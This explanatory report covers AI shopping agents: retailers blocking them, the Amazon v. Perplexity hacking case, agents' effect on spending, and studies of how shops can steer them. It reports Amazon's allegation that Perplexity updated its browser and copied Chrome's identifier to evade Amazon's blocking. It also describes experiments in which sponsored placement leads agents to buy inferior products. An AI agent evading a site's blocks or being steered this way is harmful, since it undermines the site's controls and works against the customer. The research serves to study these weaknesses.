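The advantage also depends partly on Amazon's policy. Walmart's systems can find a customer's usual coffee for Muse without sharing the purchase history, and Amazon could do the same for a customer's usual deodorant.

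Home Depot has a similar worry but still wants to work with agents. Agents may improve the shopping experience without building relationships with customers, the trade publication CX Dive noted in a report on the chain's plans. Brown told CX Dive that Home Depot wanted to take part early to learn what customers respond to. The chain is also studying how to keep its own brand voice when people reach it through a chatbot. A retailer that blocks agents protects its relationship with customers for now, but learns less about how customers use agents.

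### What do other merchants expect?

In a PYMNTS survey, 80% of merchants expected to pay a fee or commission on sales made through agents. That gives Amazon another reason to worry about its advertising revenue. If a merchant spends $5 on Amazon ads for every $50 lamp it sells, an agent charging a 5% commission would cost it only $2.50 for the same sale. The merchant might then move some of its advertising budget from Amazon to the company that runs the agent.

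These amounts are invented, and agents could cost more than ads. The survey shows what merchants expect, not what they have agreed to pay. Merchants might also pay for both, the way many now advertise on search engines as well as on Amazon.

A separate PYMNTS report found that only 15% of merchants had product data ready for agents to read. An agent shopping for a medium waterproof jacket needs the material, size, price and stock in separate, labelled fields. Many shops have some of this information only in photos or written descriptions.

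This helps explain why many smaller merchants have not connected to agents, even if they don't object to them. It also lends some support to Jassy's complaint about wrong prices, since an agent working from incomplete data will make more mistakes. But it doesn't explain Amazon's block, because Amazon has a detailed catalogue that its own assistant already uses.

### The talks between Amazon and Meta

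Amazon and Meta have met several times to discuss connecting Muse to Amazon's store, Herrera reported on 25 November. The main issues are how a deal would handle search results and advertising. The companies also haven't settled exactly how Muse would connect. Both declined to comment, and it was unclear whether they would reach an agreement, which both chief executives would probably have to approve.

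The issues discussed in the talks are some of the best evidence for the commercial explanation. If security were the only obstacle, the talks would mostly be about logins and identification. Search results matter for both commercial and non-commercial reasons, though. Amazon is worried about the quality of what Muse would show people, and whoever ranks the results also decides how much an advertisement is worth.

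Jassy confirmed at a Semafor conference on 17 November that Amazon was talking to each of the companies behind these agents. He said Amazon had never ruled out admitting them, but the agents would have to offer customers a good experience and Amazon a fair exchange of value. He had already asked for the right "value exchange" in Davos, long before Amazon blocked Muse.

Neither Amazon nor Meta has explained what a fair exchange would be. Meta could pay Amazon for access, or Amazon could send sponsored products to Muse along with the ordinary results. Sponsored products would protect Amazon's revenue, but they could make Muse less useful to people who want an agent to ignore ads. Amazon also expects Alexa for Shopping to remain the main agent in its store, so it has little reason to give Muse everything its own assistant has.

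## Can a retailer legally keep an agent out?

In the United States, a retailer can still block AI agents with technical measures and ban them in its conditions of use. It is less likely to win a hacking case against the company that makes the agent, at least when the agent works through a browser on the customer's own computer. The agent worked this way in *Amazon v. Perplexity* (No. 26-1444), which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, decided on 4 August 2026. According to *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, this was the first federal appeals court to rule on how hacking law applies to such agents.

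### From a warning letter to the appeals court

The dispute predates Comet, Perplexity's browser. According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon alleged that an earlier Perplexity tool, "Buy with Pro", placed orders in November 2024 through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon said it first detected Comet's assistant in its store in August 2025 and told Perplexity to stop. Perplexity then released new versions of the browser to avoid detection, according to Amazon.

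In a letter to Perplexity's chief executive on 31 October 2025, Amazon accused the company of refusing to operate openly (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Perplexity replied in a blog post that Amazon was bullying it and that the demands threatened all internet users (Engadget, *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*). Amazon sued a few days later, arguing in its complaint that trespass was just as unlawful when it involved "code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act*, 2025).

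The case then went through these steps:

- **9 March 2026:** Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the two sides argue the case. Perplexity had to stop using Comet's agent to buy from Amazon, Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reported.
- **By 17 March:** Two appeals judges suspended the order, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026). It could have kept Comet out for little more than a week.
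- **4 August:** After a hearing in June, a panel of three judges vacated (cancelled) the injunction and sent the case back to the district court.
- **18 August:** Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider. Davis, in *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent*, reports its argument that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for agents entering their secure systems.
- **10 September:** The court refused, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).
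- **21 September:** Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court.

A party normally has 90 days after such a refusal to ask the Supreme Court to take the case, which gives Amazon until 9 December. No court has yet made a final decision on whether Perplexity broke the law.

### What Amazon had to prove

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed to stop people from breaking into computers. The law applies to any "protected computer", which includes computers used in commerce between states and therefore practically every online shop. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and a company that suffers a loss can sue.

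To win its suit, Amazon has to prove four things, as SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026) explains:

1. Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer.
2. It had no authorisation to do so, or went beyond the authorisation it had.
3. By doing this, it obtained information from a protected computer.
4. The loss came to at least $5,000 within one year.

Amazon had met the loss threshold in the district court, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), so loss was not the obstacle. Amazon also had a good case on authorisation, because it had repeatedly told Perplexity to stay out. According to FindLaw, Judge Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's.

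The appeals judges stopped at the first element. If Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon's computers at all, it didn't matter whether Amazon had authorised it.

### How Comet's assistant shops

Comet runs on the customer's computer, as Chrome or Safari does. Its optional AI agent, called the Assistant, can use websites at the customer's request. An order for printer paper would work roughly like this:

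1. The customer asks the Assistant to find the paper.
2. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it on the customer's computer.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers send back an instruction, such as which product to click.
5. The browser clicks the product, which sends Amazon another request from the customer's computer.

The judges found that the Assistant could not work entirely on its own because it needed both the customer's direction and Perplexity's instructions, according to the opinion quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

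The judges took the clearest technical account from *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed jointly with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and three other organisations. The brief states that Perplexity's servers never directly access Amazon's. Rijo reports that the judges considered this consistent with how both companies described the system.

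The Assistant can work inside a customer's account without Perplexity's model receiving the password. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla employee, explains that the browser already holds the data that keeps the customer signed in. When the agent has the browser open a page, the browser sends that data to the shop as usual.

### Why the customer "accesses" Amazon

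Judge Milan Smith's opinion started with the word "access". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had defined it as entering a computer system or a part of one, such as a folder or database. The question was therefore who entered Amazon's computers.

The Assistant couldn't be the "whoever" that the CFAA punishes for accessing a computer without authorisation, because in federal law that word means a person or an organisation. Smith called the Assistant "a tool, not a person" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

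That alone doesn't help Perplexity much, because Amazon sued the company rather than its software, and a company can still be responsible for access it gains through a tool. The judges also had to decide who was using the Assistant to access Amazon, and they concluded that it was the customer. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, but this by itself doesn't amount to accessing Amazon's servers.

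Perplexity can be compared to someone who stays at home and tells a shopper over the phone which aisle to try. That person has not entered the shop. Judge Eric Tung, another member of the panel, suggested at the June hearing that the user might instead be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers itself, Stockopedia reported. The phone comparison fits Comet better, because the browser on the customer's computer makes every request to Amazon.

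The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary customers criminals for helping Perplexity get in, and doubted that Congress intended this.

The ruling doesn't completely remove this reasonable concern. If customers are the ones accessing Amazon, a retailer might argue that using a banned agent makes their access unauthorised. That argument is difficult to make because the customer has a valid account. Still, Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's post, lists claims against users among the questions the ruling raises.

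### Amazon's best arguments

Amazon's main precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the same appeals court decided in 2016. Power ran a website that brought together people's accounts on several social networks. Users gave Power their Facebook logins, and Facebook told Power to stop. The court held that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even when users have shared their logins, and that continuing to access the platform after a formal demand to stop violates the CFAA, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains.

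As in *Power Ventures*, customers gave Comet access to their accounts, Amazon objected in writing, and Perplexity carried on. If that decision applied directly, the customers' permission would not have protected Perplexity.

The panel answered that *Power Ventures* was mostly about authorisation, not access. This is a fair reading, although a company can only be liable for unauthorised access if it accessed something. A more persuasive difference is that Power's own computers contacted Facebook, whereas Comet's requests come from the customer's computer. For McCarthy, the key distinction is the finding that users entered through their own computers.

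A later case, *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), pointed the other way. A district court held that a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to the user didn't access Meta's servers. But this didn't settle the matter either, because the Assistant does more than collect data passively, as the panel acknowledged. It also clicks links and places orders.

Amazon emphasized that difference. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Safari filling in an address at checkout, while Amazon pointed out that Perplexity itself had likened it to an efficient human shopper. Amazon's argument is stronger, since autofill doesn't choose what to buy. The judges didn't decide which comparison was right. An agent can choose the product and still work through a browser that the customer controls.

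Amazon also complained that Comet disguised its agent. A browser sends each website a line of text, called a user-agent string, that identifies the browser. Comet's string identified it as Google Chrome, so Amazon couldn't tell the Assistant from a person. Amazon wanted a string that identified the agent so that Amazon could block it.

Educated Guesswork gives a technical reason for copying Chrome's user-agent string. Some websites switch off features for browsers they don't recognise, so new browsers imitate established ones. Chrome's own string contains the names of older software for the same reason. This explains why Comet would imitate Chrome when a person is browsing, but not why Perplexity couldn't add a signal when the agent takes over.

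The disguise mattered less in court than it might seem, because it doesn't change whose computer contacts Amazon. It may still be relevant to authorisation or to a claim based on Amazon's terms.

### Would the agent have caused irreparable harm?

To get a preliminary injunction, Amazon also had to show that it would probably suffer irreparable harm without one, that the balance of hardship favoured it and that the order would serve the public. SCC Online reports that the judges considered its evidence of harm weak. They found limited evidence of a cybersecurity risk. They treated a worse shopping experience as a more abstract harm than customers receiving the wrong product. They also expected the Assistant to be blamed by its users, who had chosen it.

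That last assumption is debatable. A customer who sees a wrong price in Comet may well blame Comet, but one who receives the wrong item in an Amazon box may complain to Amazon first.

Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", MediaPost reports. This part of the decision depended on the hacking claim, because the judges saw little public benefit in banning something that probably didn't break the law Amazon cited.

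The outcome matters to other industries too. The National Retail Federation, an airline association and a group representing news publishers filed briefs in the appeal.

### Why the California claim fell too

Amazon had also sued under California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. The state law looks more favourable to Amazon because it covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or "causes" access to one. Its definition of access includes causing input to a computer or causing it to process data.

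Amazon could therefore argue that Perplexity causes access whenever its servers send the browser a command to click. The panel accepted that the state definition might be broader than the federal one, but concluded that the customer was the person accessing Amazon or causing the access, so the two claims would "rise and fall together", according to Rijo.

This part of the ruling seems less secure than the federal part. Two parties can cause the same event. The customer causes the visit by asking for paper, and Perplexity arguably causes a particular click by sending the instruction. California's courts have the final say on what the state law means, so they could eventually read it differently.

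### Can the retailer just block the agent?

A retailer can still block agents. The ruling doesn't give Perplexity a right to use Amazon's store or require Amazon to let agents in, and Amazon blocked Meta's Muse in September, more than six weeks after losing the appeal.

Blocking an agent is quicker than suing its developer, but the developer can update the agent to avoid detection, as Perplexity allegedly did, and the retailer may then have to find another way to block it.

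It is unclear whether a company that deliberately gets round a block loses the protection of the August ruling. Under the panel's reasoning, the customer could still be the one who enters. But Goldman thinks the opinion gives courts reason to look more closely at what a software company does to help its users, and that a company that does enough could become the legally responsible party. Designing an update specifically to defeat a retailer's block might well be enough.

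### The legal force of conditions of use

The judges wrote in a footnote that their decision didn't impair Amazon's ability to regulate access to its site through terms for its users, such as its conditions of use. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon shifted its emphasis to contract law after losing on hacking law.

A contract claim doesn't depend on who "accesses" a computer, but Amazon has to show that its terms cover what happened. In November 2025, the terms banned "data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools" and the use of account information for a third party's benefit, Engadget reported. An assistant that orders one box of paper doesn't clearly fall under either ban because, although it is automated, its main purpose is to buy something for the customer, not to collect data for Perplexity. Amazon also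 told the court that its conditions required agents to identify themselves, and that requirement covers such an assistant much more clearly.

The bigger difficulty is who can be held to the terms. A contract normally binds only those who agreed to it. Amazon has three main options:

| Against whom | What Amazon could do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | Close the account or sue for breach of contract | Amazon would lose or antagonise its own customers |
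| The agent's maker, if it has accepted the terms | Sue for breach of contract | Amazon must show that the maker agreed and that the terms cover the agent |
| The agent's maker, if it hasn't | Sue for causing customers to break their contracts | Amazon must usually show that the maker knew about the contract and caused the breach |

Amazon's letter would help with the last option, since Perplexity would struggle to claim it didn't know about the terms. But contract law can be less useful to a retailer than hacking law, because it carries no criminal penalty and damages usually depend on the loss the breach caused. Amazon might find it hard to calculate how much it lost when a customer ignored some advertisements.

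The judges limited their decision to "access" under the CFAA, on the facts before them. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the area of law that covers civil wrongs such as trespass and interference with property.

Goldman sees a problem with giving websites too much power through contracts. If people had to check every site's terms before using a new tool, they could face legal claims for everyday activities. But Goldman also asks why the law shouldn't support Amazon's wishes, since the company had stated them clearly. Retailers need some way to keep out hostile software, but they can use the same power to block software that merely costs them money.

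### What if the agent runs on its maker's servers?

The August ruling depends on facts that Amazon now disputes. In its amended complaint, Amazon accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court with a claim that conflicted with evidence from Perplexity's own servers, Constantin reports. If Amazon can show that those servers contacted its store directly, that would undermine one of the main reasons for treating the customer as the one who accessed the store.

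Many agents don't run on the customer's computer in the first place. Meta's Muse uses a separate virtual machine for each user, for example. The same purchase can involve quite different arrangements:

| How the agent buys the paper | Whose computer contacts the shop? | Whose account? | Who "accesses" the shop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet's Assistant, as the panel described it | The customer's | The customer's | The customer |
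| A browser on the maker's server, after a specific request | The maker's | The customer's | Unclear |
| The same browser, reordering every month unprompted | The maker's | The customer's | Unclear, with a stronger case against the maker |
| Buy with Pro, as Amazon described it | Probably the maker's | The maker's | Probably the maker |

Except in the first row, the last two columns go beyond what the panel decided. In the second row, the two parts of the panel's reasoning lead to different answers. The agent is still a tool, and the customer still asked for the paper. But the maker's servers now contact the retailer, and the judges understood that Perplexity's servers never did.

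There are good reasons to treat the customer as the one who enters even then. An employee who visits a shop's website through a remote computer in a data centre is still the visitor, even though another company owns the computer. Goldman mentions the *Cablevision* copyright case, which raised a similar question. Cablevision let customers record television programmes on its equipment, and the court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button.

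An agent's maker does more than rent out a computer, though. It runs the browser, supplies the model that chooses each click, and may store the customer's password. This is much closer to Tung's comparison, in which the customer hands over a key. Supplying software to customers doesn't always protect its maker, either. In Goldman's other example, *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. By Goldman's account, RMG relayed the brokers' requests through its own network addresses to avoid blocks.

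The panel probably gave more weight to the technical facts than to the word "tool", so an agent that runs on its maker's servers has weaker protection than Comet. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), direct contact between servers, or an agent that acts more independently, could still lead to liability. The monthly reorder has both problems, because the customer may have given the instruction weeks earlier and forgotten it.

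If a court decided that the maker was the one accessing the retailer's computers, it would have to consider authorisation, and *Power Ventures* would be much harder to distinguish. The retailer could then override the customer's permission by sending the maker a letter. The same order for paper might be lawful if the agent ran on the customer's laptop but unlawful if it ran in a data centre, even if the customer saw no difference. Wilson Sonsini advises companies that make agents to avoid connecting their servers directly to other companies' websites.

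A broad rule against such agents could also hurt Amazon. If a written objection were enough to make an agent's owner liable, a merchant that had opted out of Buy for Me by email could sue Amazon over any later orders the agent placed on the merchant's website.

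## Do people use these agents, and do they buy more?

Many shoppers have at least tried the retailers' own agents, and those who use them place larger orders. Walmart reported in November 2026 that baskets were 40% larger with Sparky, and Amazon gives nearly the same figure for Alexa for Shopping. Neither figure proves that the agent made anyone buy more, because people may use an agent when they already have a lot to buy.

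### How many people use them?

Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, told analysts on 19 November that US use of Sparky in the third quarter (August to October) was more than double that of a year earlier, according to Gelonghui, a Chinese financial news service. Sparky launched in June 2025, so the comparison is with its first full quarter, when many customers had probably never noticed it.

The best clue to the number of users dates from February. Curry (2026), in *Walmart*, reported for the technology site eWeek that about half of the people with Walmart's app had interacted with Sparky at least once, but that Walmart hadn't disclosed how many used it daily. That half includes anyone who asked one question and never came back. The share is also hard to turn into a number of people. More than 150 million customers use Walmart's website or visit its stores each week, according to D'Innocenzio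 (2026), in *Walmart raises its outlook for the year for the 3rd time*, but many of them may not have the app.

Amazon's figure of more than 400 million customers has a similar weakness, since it covers a whole year. The company's second-quarter results show the trend better. Active users of Alexa for Shopping nearly doubled during the quarter, and interactions rose more than fivefold from a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Puts AI Agents to Work as Sales Top $200 Billion* (2026). But Amazon merged Rufus into Alexa+ in the middle of that quarter, so some of the new users may have come across the assistant in a new place without seeking it out.

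It is also unclear what counts as using an agent. In March, Walmart executive Daniel Danker explained that Sparky sometimes starts the conversation (Walmart, *Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026*, 2026). If a household buys detergent every 56 days and 53 days have passed, Sparky may offer to add a bottle to the cart. If Walmart counts each accepted offer as use, it can raise its usage figures by showing more offers.

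Danker said Walmart's search box, rather than Sparky, still accounted for the vast majority of items that customers added to their carts at that time. If Sparky's share had been 5%, doubling it would still have left 90% of items to be added in other ways.

### What the spending figures compare

| Company and date | Figure | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart, February 2026 | Average order value 35% higher | Customers who don't use Sparky |
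| Amazon, July 2026 | US customers spend over 40% more per order | Customers who don't use Alexa for Shopping |
| Walmart, November 2026 | Baskets 40% larger | Not clear |

The November figure is the newest but the hardest to interpret. Walmart could be comparing Sparky's users with other customers, as it did in February, or the same customers' baskets with and without Sparky. The second comparison would be better evidence because it would remove differences between customers, such as family size.

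"Basket size" can mean the number of items or their total price. A basket with 40% more items may cost much less than 40% more if the extra items are cheap. So the apparent rise from 35% to 40% between February and November could come from a change in what Walmart measured.

The figure also includes almost no use of the feature that turns a photographed list into a cart, because Walmart released it on 30 October, the day before the quarter ended.

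### Why a larger basket doesn't prove the agent caused it

The agent may be what "drives" larger baskets, as the headline on Best's article states, but the same gap could appear if people tend to use Sparky when they were going to buy more anyway.

Suppose customers make only two kinds of shopping trip. A stock-up trip costs $100 and a top-up trip costs $20, whether or not the customer uses Sparky. People find Sparky more useful when they have a lot to buy, so it has a larger share of the stock-up trips:

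| | Stock-up trips | Top-up trips | Average basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Sparky | 80% | 20% | $84 |
| Without Sparky | 50% | 50% | $60 |

The first average is 0.8 × $100 + 0.2 × $20 = $84, and the second is 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $20 = $60. Baskets are 40% larger with Sparky, even though Sparky didn't increase spending on any trip. This is a selection effect, because the two groups differed before the agent did anything.

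If Sparky does add 10% to every basket, its stock-up trips cost $110 and its top-up trips $22. If about 70% of Sparky trips are stock-ups, the average is $83.60, and the gap is again about 40%. So the same headline figure is consistent with a true effect of zero, 10% or 40%.

People who buy more items also have more chances to use an agent. If a shopper has a 2% chance of asking Sparky about any one item, someone buying five items has about a 10% chance of using it at least once, and someone buying 40 has about a 55% chance. So even if people used Sparky at random, orders that involved it would be larger than average.

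Danker's account of what people buy supports the idea that they use Sparky for different kinds of shopping trips. Customers mostly use the search box for groceries such as bananas, bread, milk and eggs, while popular items on Sparky include phone chargers and tyres. Tyres suit a conversation because few people remember the size they need, and a set of four is expensive. Chargers are cheap, though, so the difference in products can raise or lower the average order value. Sparky also offers to add the usual items for people who buy the same things every week, and their orders may well be large already.

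Sparky's users may also be people who would spend more anyway. If that were the whole explanation, and the keenest customers had tried Sparky first, the gap should have shrunk as ordinary shoppers joined. It apparently didn't shrink between February and November, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation because the two figures may measure different things.

Sparky probably does lead people to buy more. It can remind them of things they would have forgotten, and Walmart designed it to suggest products that go with what's already in the cart. Danker listed "How do we build a full basket?" among the questions it works on. But a 40% increase caused by Sparky would be surprisingly large, since many customers use it for a single question.

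### Can Walmart's overall sales settle it?

Walmart's US online sales grew 23% in the third quarter, when Sparky's use more than doubled. We can't infer much about Sparky from that growth either. If Sparky's share of online orders had risen from 5% to 10%, and Sparky itself had made each of those orders 40% larger, the average online order would have grown by only about 2%.

Delivery speed is an obvious alternative explanation. Walmart can now deliver to 96% of US households in three hours or less, and David Guggina, who runs its US business, called speed a competitive advantage (James, 2026, *Walmart's e-commerce boom driven by fulfillment speed*). Faster delivery could also make individual orders larger, if customers who used to drive to the store for weekly groceries start ordering them online.

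In October, Guggina credited AI with marked gains in average order value and in conversion, the share of visits that end in a purchase. Silberstein (2026), in *AI is ‘reshaping’ Walmart and Sparky is leading the charge*, reports that Guggina was referring to behind-the-scenes automation as well as Sparky, and listed faster delivery among the gains. Because Walmart improved several things in the same year, its sales can't show how much Sparky contributed.

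D'Innocenzio reported that combined sales at Walmart's established stores and websites grew 2.9%, compared with 4.5% in the same quarter a year earlier. Larger baskets among Sparky users therefore don't necessarily mean faster growth for the company, though growth might have slowed more without Sparky.

### What would a randomised test show?

Walmart could separate Sparky's effect from the selection effect by choosing at random which customers see it. For example, it could show the Sparky button to half of a large group of new app users and hide it from the rest for three months. Both halves would have about the same share of large families, keen cooks and people who need tyres, so any sizeable difference in spending would come from Sparky.

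The test would have to count everyone in each half, including people who saw the button and never pressed it. Comparing only those who pressed it would reintroduce the selection effect. Suppose 20% of the first half use Sparky, and that half spends 2% more overall than the other. If the button doesn't affect people who ignore it, and users would otherwise have spent about as much as everyone else, Sparky raised its users' spending by about 10%.

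The test should also measure spending per customer, because customers can place larger orders and still spend less overall. Someone who used to place two $60 orders a week might let Sparky combine them into one $84 order after dropping a few duplicates. The average order would grow by 40%, but weekly spending would fall from $120 to $84. The customer would save money and Walmart would spend less on delivery, but its sales would fall.

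Returns matter too. If Sparky adds a $30 toy that the customer sends back in January, an order count from December still includes it.

Both companies control who sees which button, so a test like this would be easy for them to run. Gelonghui, Curry and PYMNTS don't describe one with the figures they report, and it is unclear whether Walmart or Amazon has run one privately. A retailer deciding how much to spend on an agent would have good reason to run one, and a published result would be much more informative than another comparison of users with non-users.

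### What happened when Walmart sold inside ChatGPT?

In the first version, ChatGPT could include Walmart products in its answers, and customers paid in the conversation without visiting Walmart. The two most popular purchases were vitamin and protein supplements. Danker guessed that many of these conversations didn't begin as shopping. Someone might have asked what to expect after starting a GLP-1 drug, such as the weight-loss drug Wegovy, and learned that they needed more protein.

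Danker concluded that sales in ChatGPT add to those in Walmart's own app. The difference in products makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. Someone who learns that they need more protein and buys powder through ChatGPT might otherwise have bought the same powder at Walmart that weekend. To find out, Walmart would need to compare these customers' total spending with that of similar customers who couldn't buy through ChatGPT.

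By March, Walmart had already decided to replace this checkout, which Danker called "the most rudimentary version" of the experience. Danker expected the new version within a month and described it like this:

1. ChatGPT shows a Walmart product in its answer, and the customer taps it.
2. Sparky opens inside ChatGPT, with the customer signed in to Walmart.
3. Sparky adds the product to whatever the customer has already put in their Walmart cart that week, applies any membership benefits and suggests other items.
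4. The customer pays there, or returns to the Walmart app a day later and finishes the order.

The replacement suggests that the original was poorly suited to combining purchases. A customer could easily buy protein powder alone, but may have had to order it separately from their weekly groceries, possibly with its own delivery fee. Walmart also lost the chance to suggest other products. In the new version, Sparky chooses which products appear and in what order, as it does in Walmart's own app.

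Danker gave no conversion rate for purchases inside ChatGPT or for customers whom ChatGPT sent to Walmart's site. Even if he had, a higher rate on the site would not necessarily mean that its checkout was better, because people who leave a conversation to open a shop's website are probably more determined to buy. OpenAI and Walmart could compare the checkouts by randomly assigning people who tapped the same product to one or the other.

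Combining carts may also inflate Sparky's figures. If a customer uses Sparky to add $30 of protein powder to a cart with $90 of groceries, the result is a $120 order completed with Sparky, although Sparky contributed only a quarter of it. Walmart hasn't explained how it counts such orders.

### Counting holiday visits and purchases

Walmart's latest results stop at the end of October, so they don't cover Thanksgiving (26 November), Black Friday or Cyber Monday (30 November). They also predate Muse's connection to Walmart. The company's next quarterly results will cover this year's holiday season.

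Holiday figures on "AI shopping" can describe very different behaviour. Suppose three people each buy the same $80 coffee maker on Black Friday:

| What the customer does | What it is |
|---|---|
| Clicks a link in ChatGPT and checks out on the retailer's site | A referral |
| Approves Muse's order in the conversation | Checkout with approval |
| Sets a $100 limit and lets Muse order without asking | A delegated purchase |

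Only the last customer let software make the final decision to buy. A referral is closer to a click on a search result, since the customer still sees the shop's page and places the order themselves. Adding all three sales together would give $240 connected with AI, but the agent completed only $80 of that without asking the customer.

Growth rates for referrals can also sound dramatic when AI services still send few visitors. If a shop's total traffic stays the same and the share from AI services rises from 0.2% to 1% in a year, visits from AI have grown by 400%, but 99% of visitors still come from elsewhere.

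Visit counts can miss agents that shop through a browser, because they may look like ordinary customers, especially if they don't identify themselves. The retailer may then record their orders as normal sales. A direct connection makes counting easier because the retailer knows which agent placed each order. But sales that start with Sparky inside ChatGPT would still be hard to classify, because a customer can find a product there one day and pay for it in Walmart's app the next.

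### Would people let an agent pay?

Danker doubted in March that most shopping would become fully automatic. Danker argued that people want to hand over chores, such as choosing the same butter for the eighth week in a row, but enjoy choosing clothes, beauty products and things for the home. Danker admitted that Walmart still had to learn how much customers wanted to automate beyond the chores.

This matches everyday experience, but Walmart has an interest in it being true, because people who browse can see more products and advertisements. People also differ in which kinds of shopping they enjoy, and some find choosing clothes a chore.

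The day after Sparky reached Canada, shoppers in Ottawa gave mixed reactions in interviews for *Walmart launches AI shopping assistant in Canada, but are shoppers buying in?* (Marano, 2026). Pierre LeVasseur compared AI to the computer, saying people simply have to learn it. Lucie LeVasseur worried that it might capture financial or personal information, and the couple had been caught up in a scam before. Nathalia Monteiro, who already uses AI to find recipes, liked the idea of getting product suggestions for them.

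Three people are too few to show what Canadians in general think, and they were reacting to an assistant that recommends products and builds lists. Someone can like such an assistant and still refuse to let it spend money. Lucie LeVasseur's worry matters more for an agent that pays, although Walmart keeps card numbers from outside agents. Marano notes that Walmart Canada's privacy policy lets the company collect purchase history and payment details, but that this doesn't prove Sparky can see all of them.

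Surveys about shopping agents need precise wording, because "Would you use AI to help you shop?" covers everything from comparing two kettles to having an agent order groceries every week. A better question would give an amount, a type of product and the approval rule, such as "Would you let an AI agent spend up to $50 on groceries without asking you first?" Even then, people often predict their own behaviour badly, particularly with a product they have never tried.

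Walmart could provide better evidence than a survey by publishing Agent Profiles data on how many customers set a spending limit, how high they set it and whether they keep it after the agent orders something they didn't want.

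## How well do agents choose, and can sellers influence them?

AI agents usually find the best product when a shop presents its goods neutrally, but sellers and shops can influence them easily. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) found that agents bought the best product in 78.6% of attempts in neutral mock shops, but in only 17.3% when the same shops used common sales techniques such as sponsored placement. Experiments like this test the language models that agents run on and don't measure Sparky or Alexa for Shopping directly.

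### What counts as a good choice?

Suppose a customer asks for a quiet kettle under $40. A good choice meets that request at a fair price compared with similar kettles. It also doesn't depend on irrelevant details, such as whether the kettle appears in the first or second row of the page.

Some features are harder to classify. A "best-seller" claim is useful evidence unless the seller made it up, so an agent that gives it some weight isn't necessarily making a mistake.

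Most shopping requests have no single right answer, so agents are hard to grade. Researchers can get around this by inventing requests that one product satisfies best, or by randomly changing the page and checking whether the agent's choice changes.

### A shop that pushes other products

Li and colleagues, of Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, invented the requests and built nine mock shops modelled on real sites for groceries, lodging, second-hand goods and so on. In each of 52 tasks, an agent had to buy the product that met firm requirements, such as a laptop under $1,000, and did best on preferences such as low weight. Exactly one of about 70 products was best on everything. Models from five families attempted each task three times, using the shop's web pages.

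Each shop had two versions with the same products and prices. One was neutral, and the other used eight sales techniques to favour a random set of products that never included the best one. None of the techniques relied on false statements, and the agent could always find the facts it needed before buying.

Every model family did worse in the second version. The best performer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on its low reasoning setting, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. The researchers also switched on the techniques one at a time for this model in their general shop:

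| Technique | Share of purchases that were the best product |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Sponsored placement | 63.3% |
| Ranking that favours some products | 75.0% |
| Revealing part of the price late | 83.3% |
| Any one of the other five | 90.0% to 98.3% |
| All eight together | 51.7% |

Sponsored placement alone accounted for most of the harm to agents' choices. In a separate test, the researchers moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, agents opened the product's page in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. Afterward, they opened the page in all 60 runs and bought the product in 48.

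The main reason seems to be that agents stop looking too early. In a larger shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages, GPT-5.6-Sol on its high setting found the best product in 90% of neutral runs but in none of the 50 runs with the sales techniques on. In all 50, it stopped on the first page and bought a laptop that met the firm requirements. The error is hard to catch because a customer might see nothing wrong with the laptop.

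When a request named two preferences without ranking them, the agent usually treated the first as more important. In 45 of 50 runs, it bought whichever of the products it had inspected did best on the first-named preference. When the researchers reversed the order of the preferences, it followed the new order in 41 of 50 runs.

These results probably overstate how often agents fail in real shops, because a real sponsored product is sometimes the best one. The headline rate also counts a nearly right choice as a failure. But real searches often return thousands of products, so a shop can easily place a good one far down the results.

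### Position, labels and price

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah and colleagues (2025) randomly varied the order of products in a mock shop, their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and which products had labels. With more than 3,700 choices by each of three models, they could estimate the effect of each feature separately.

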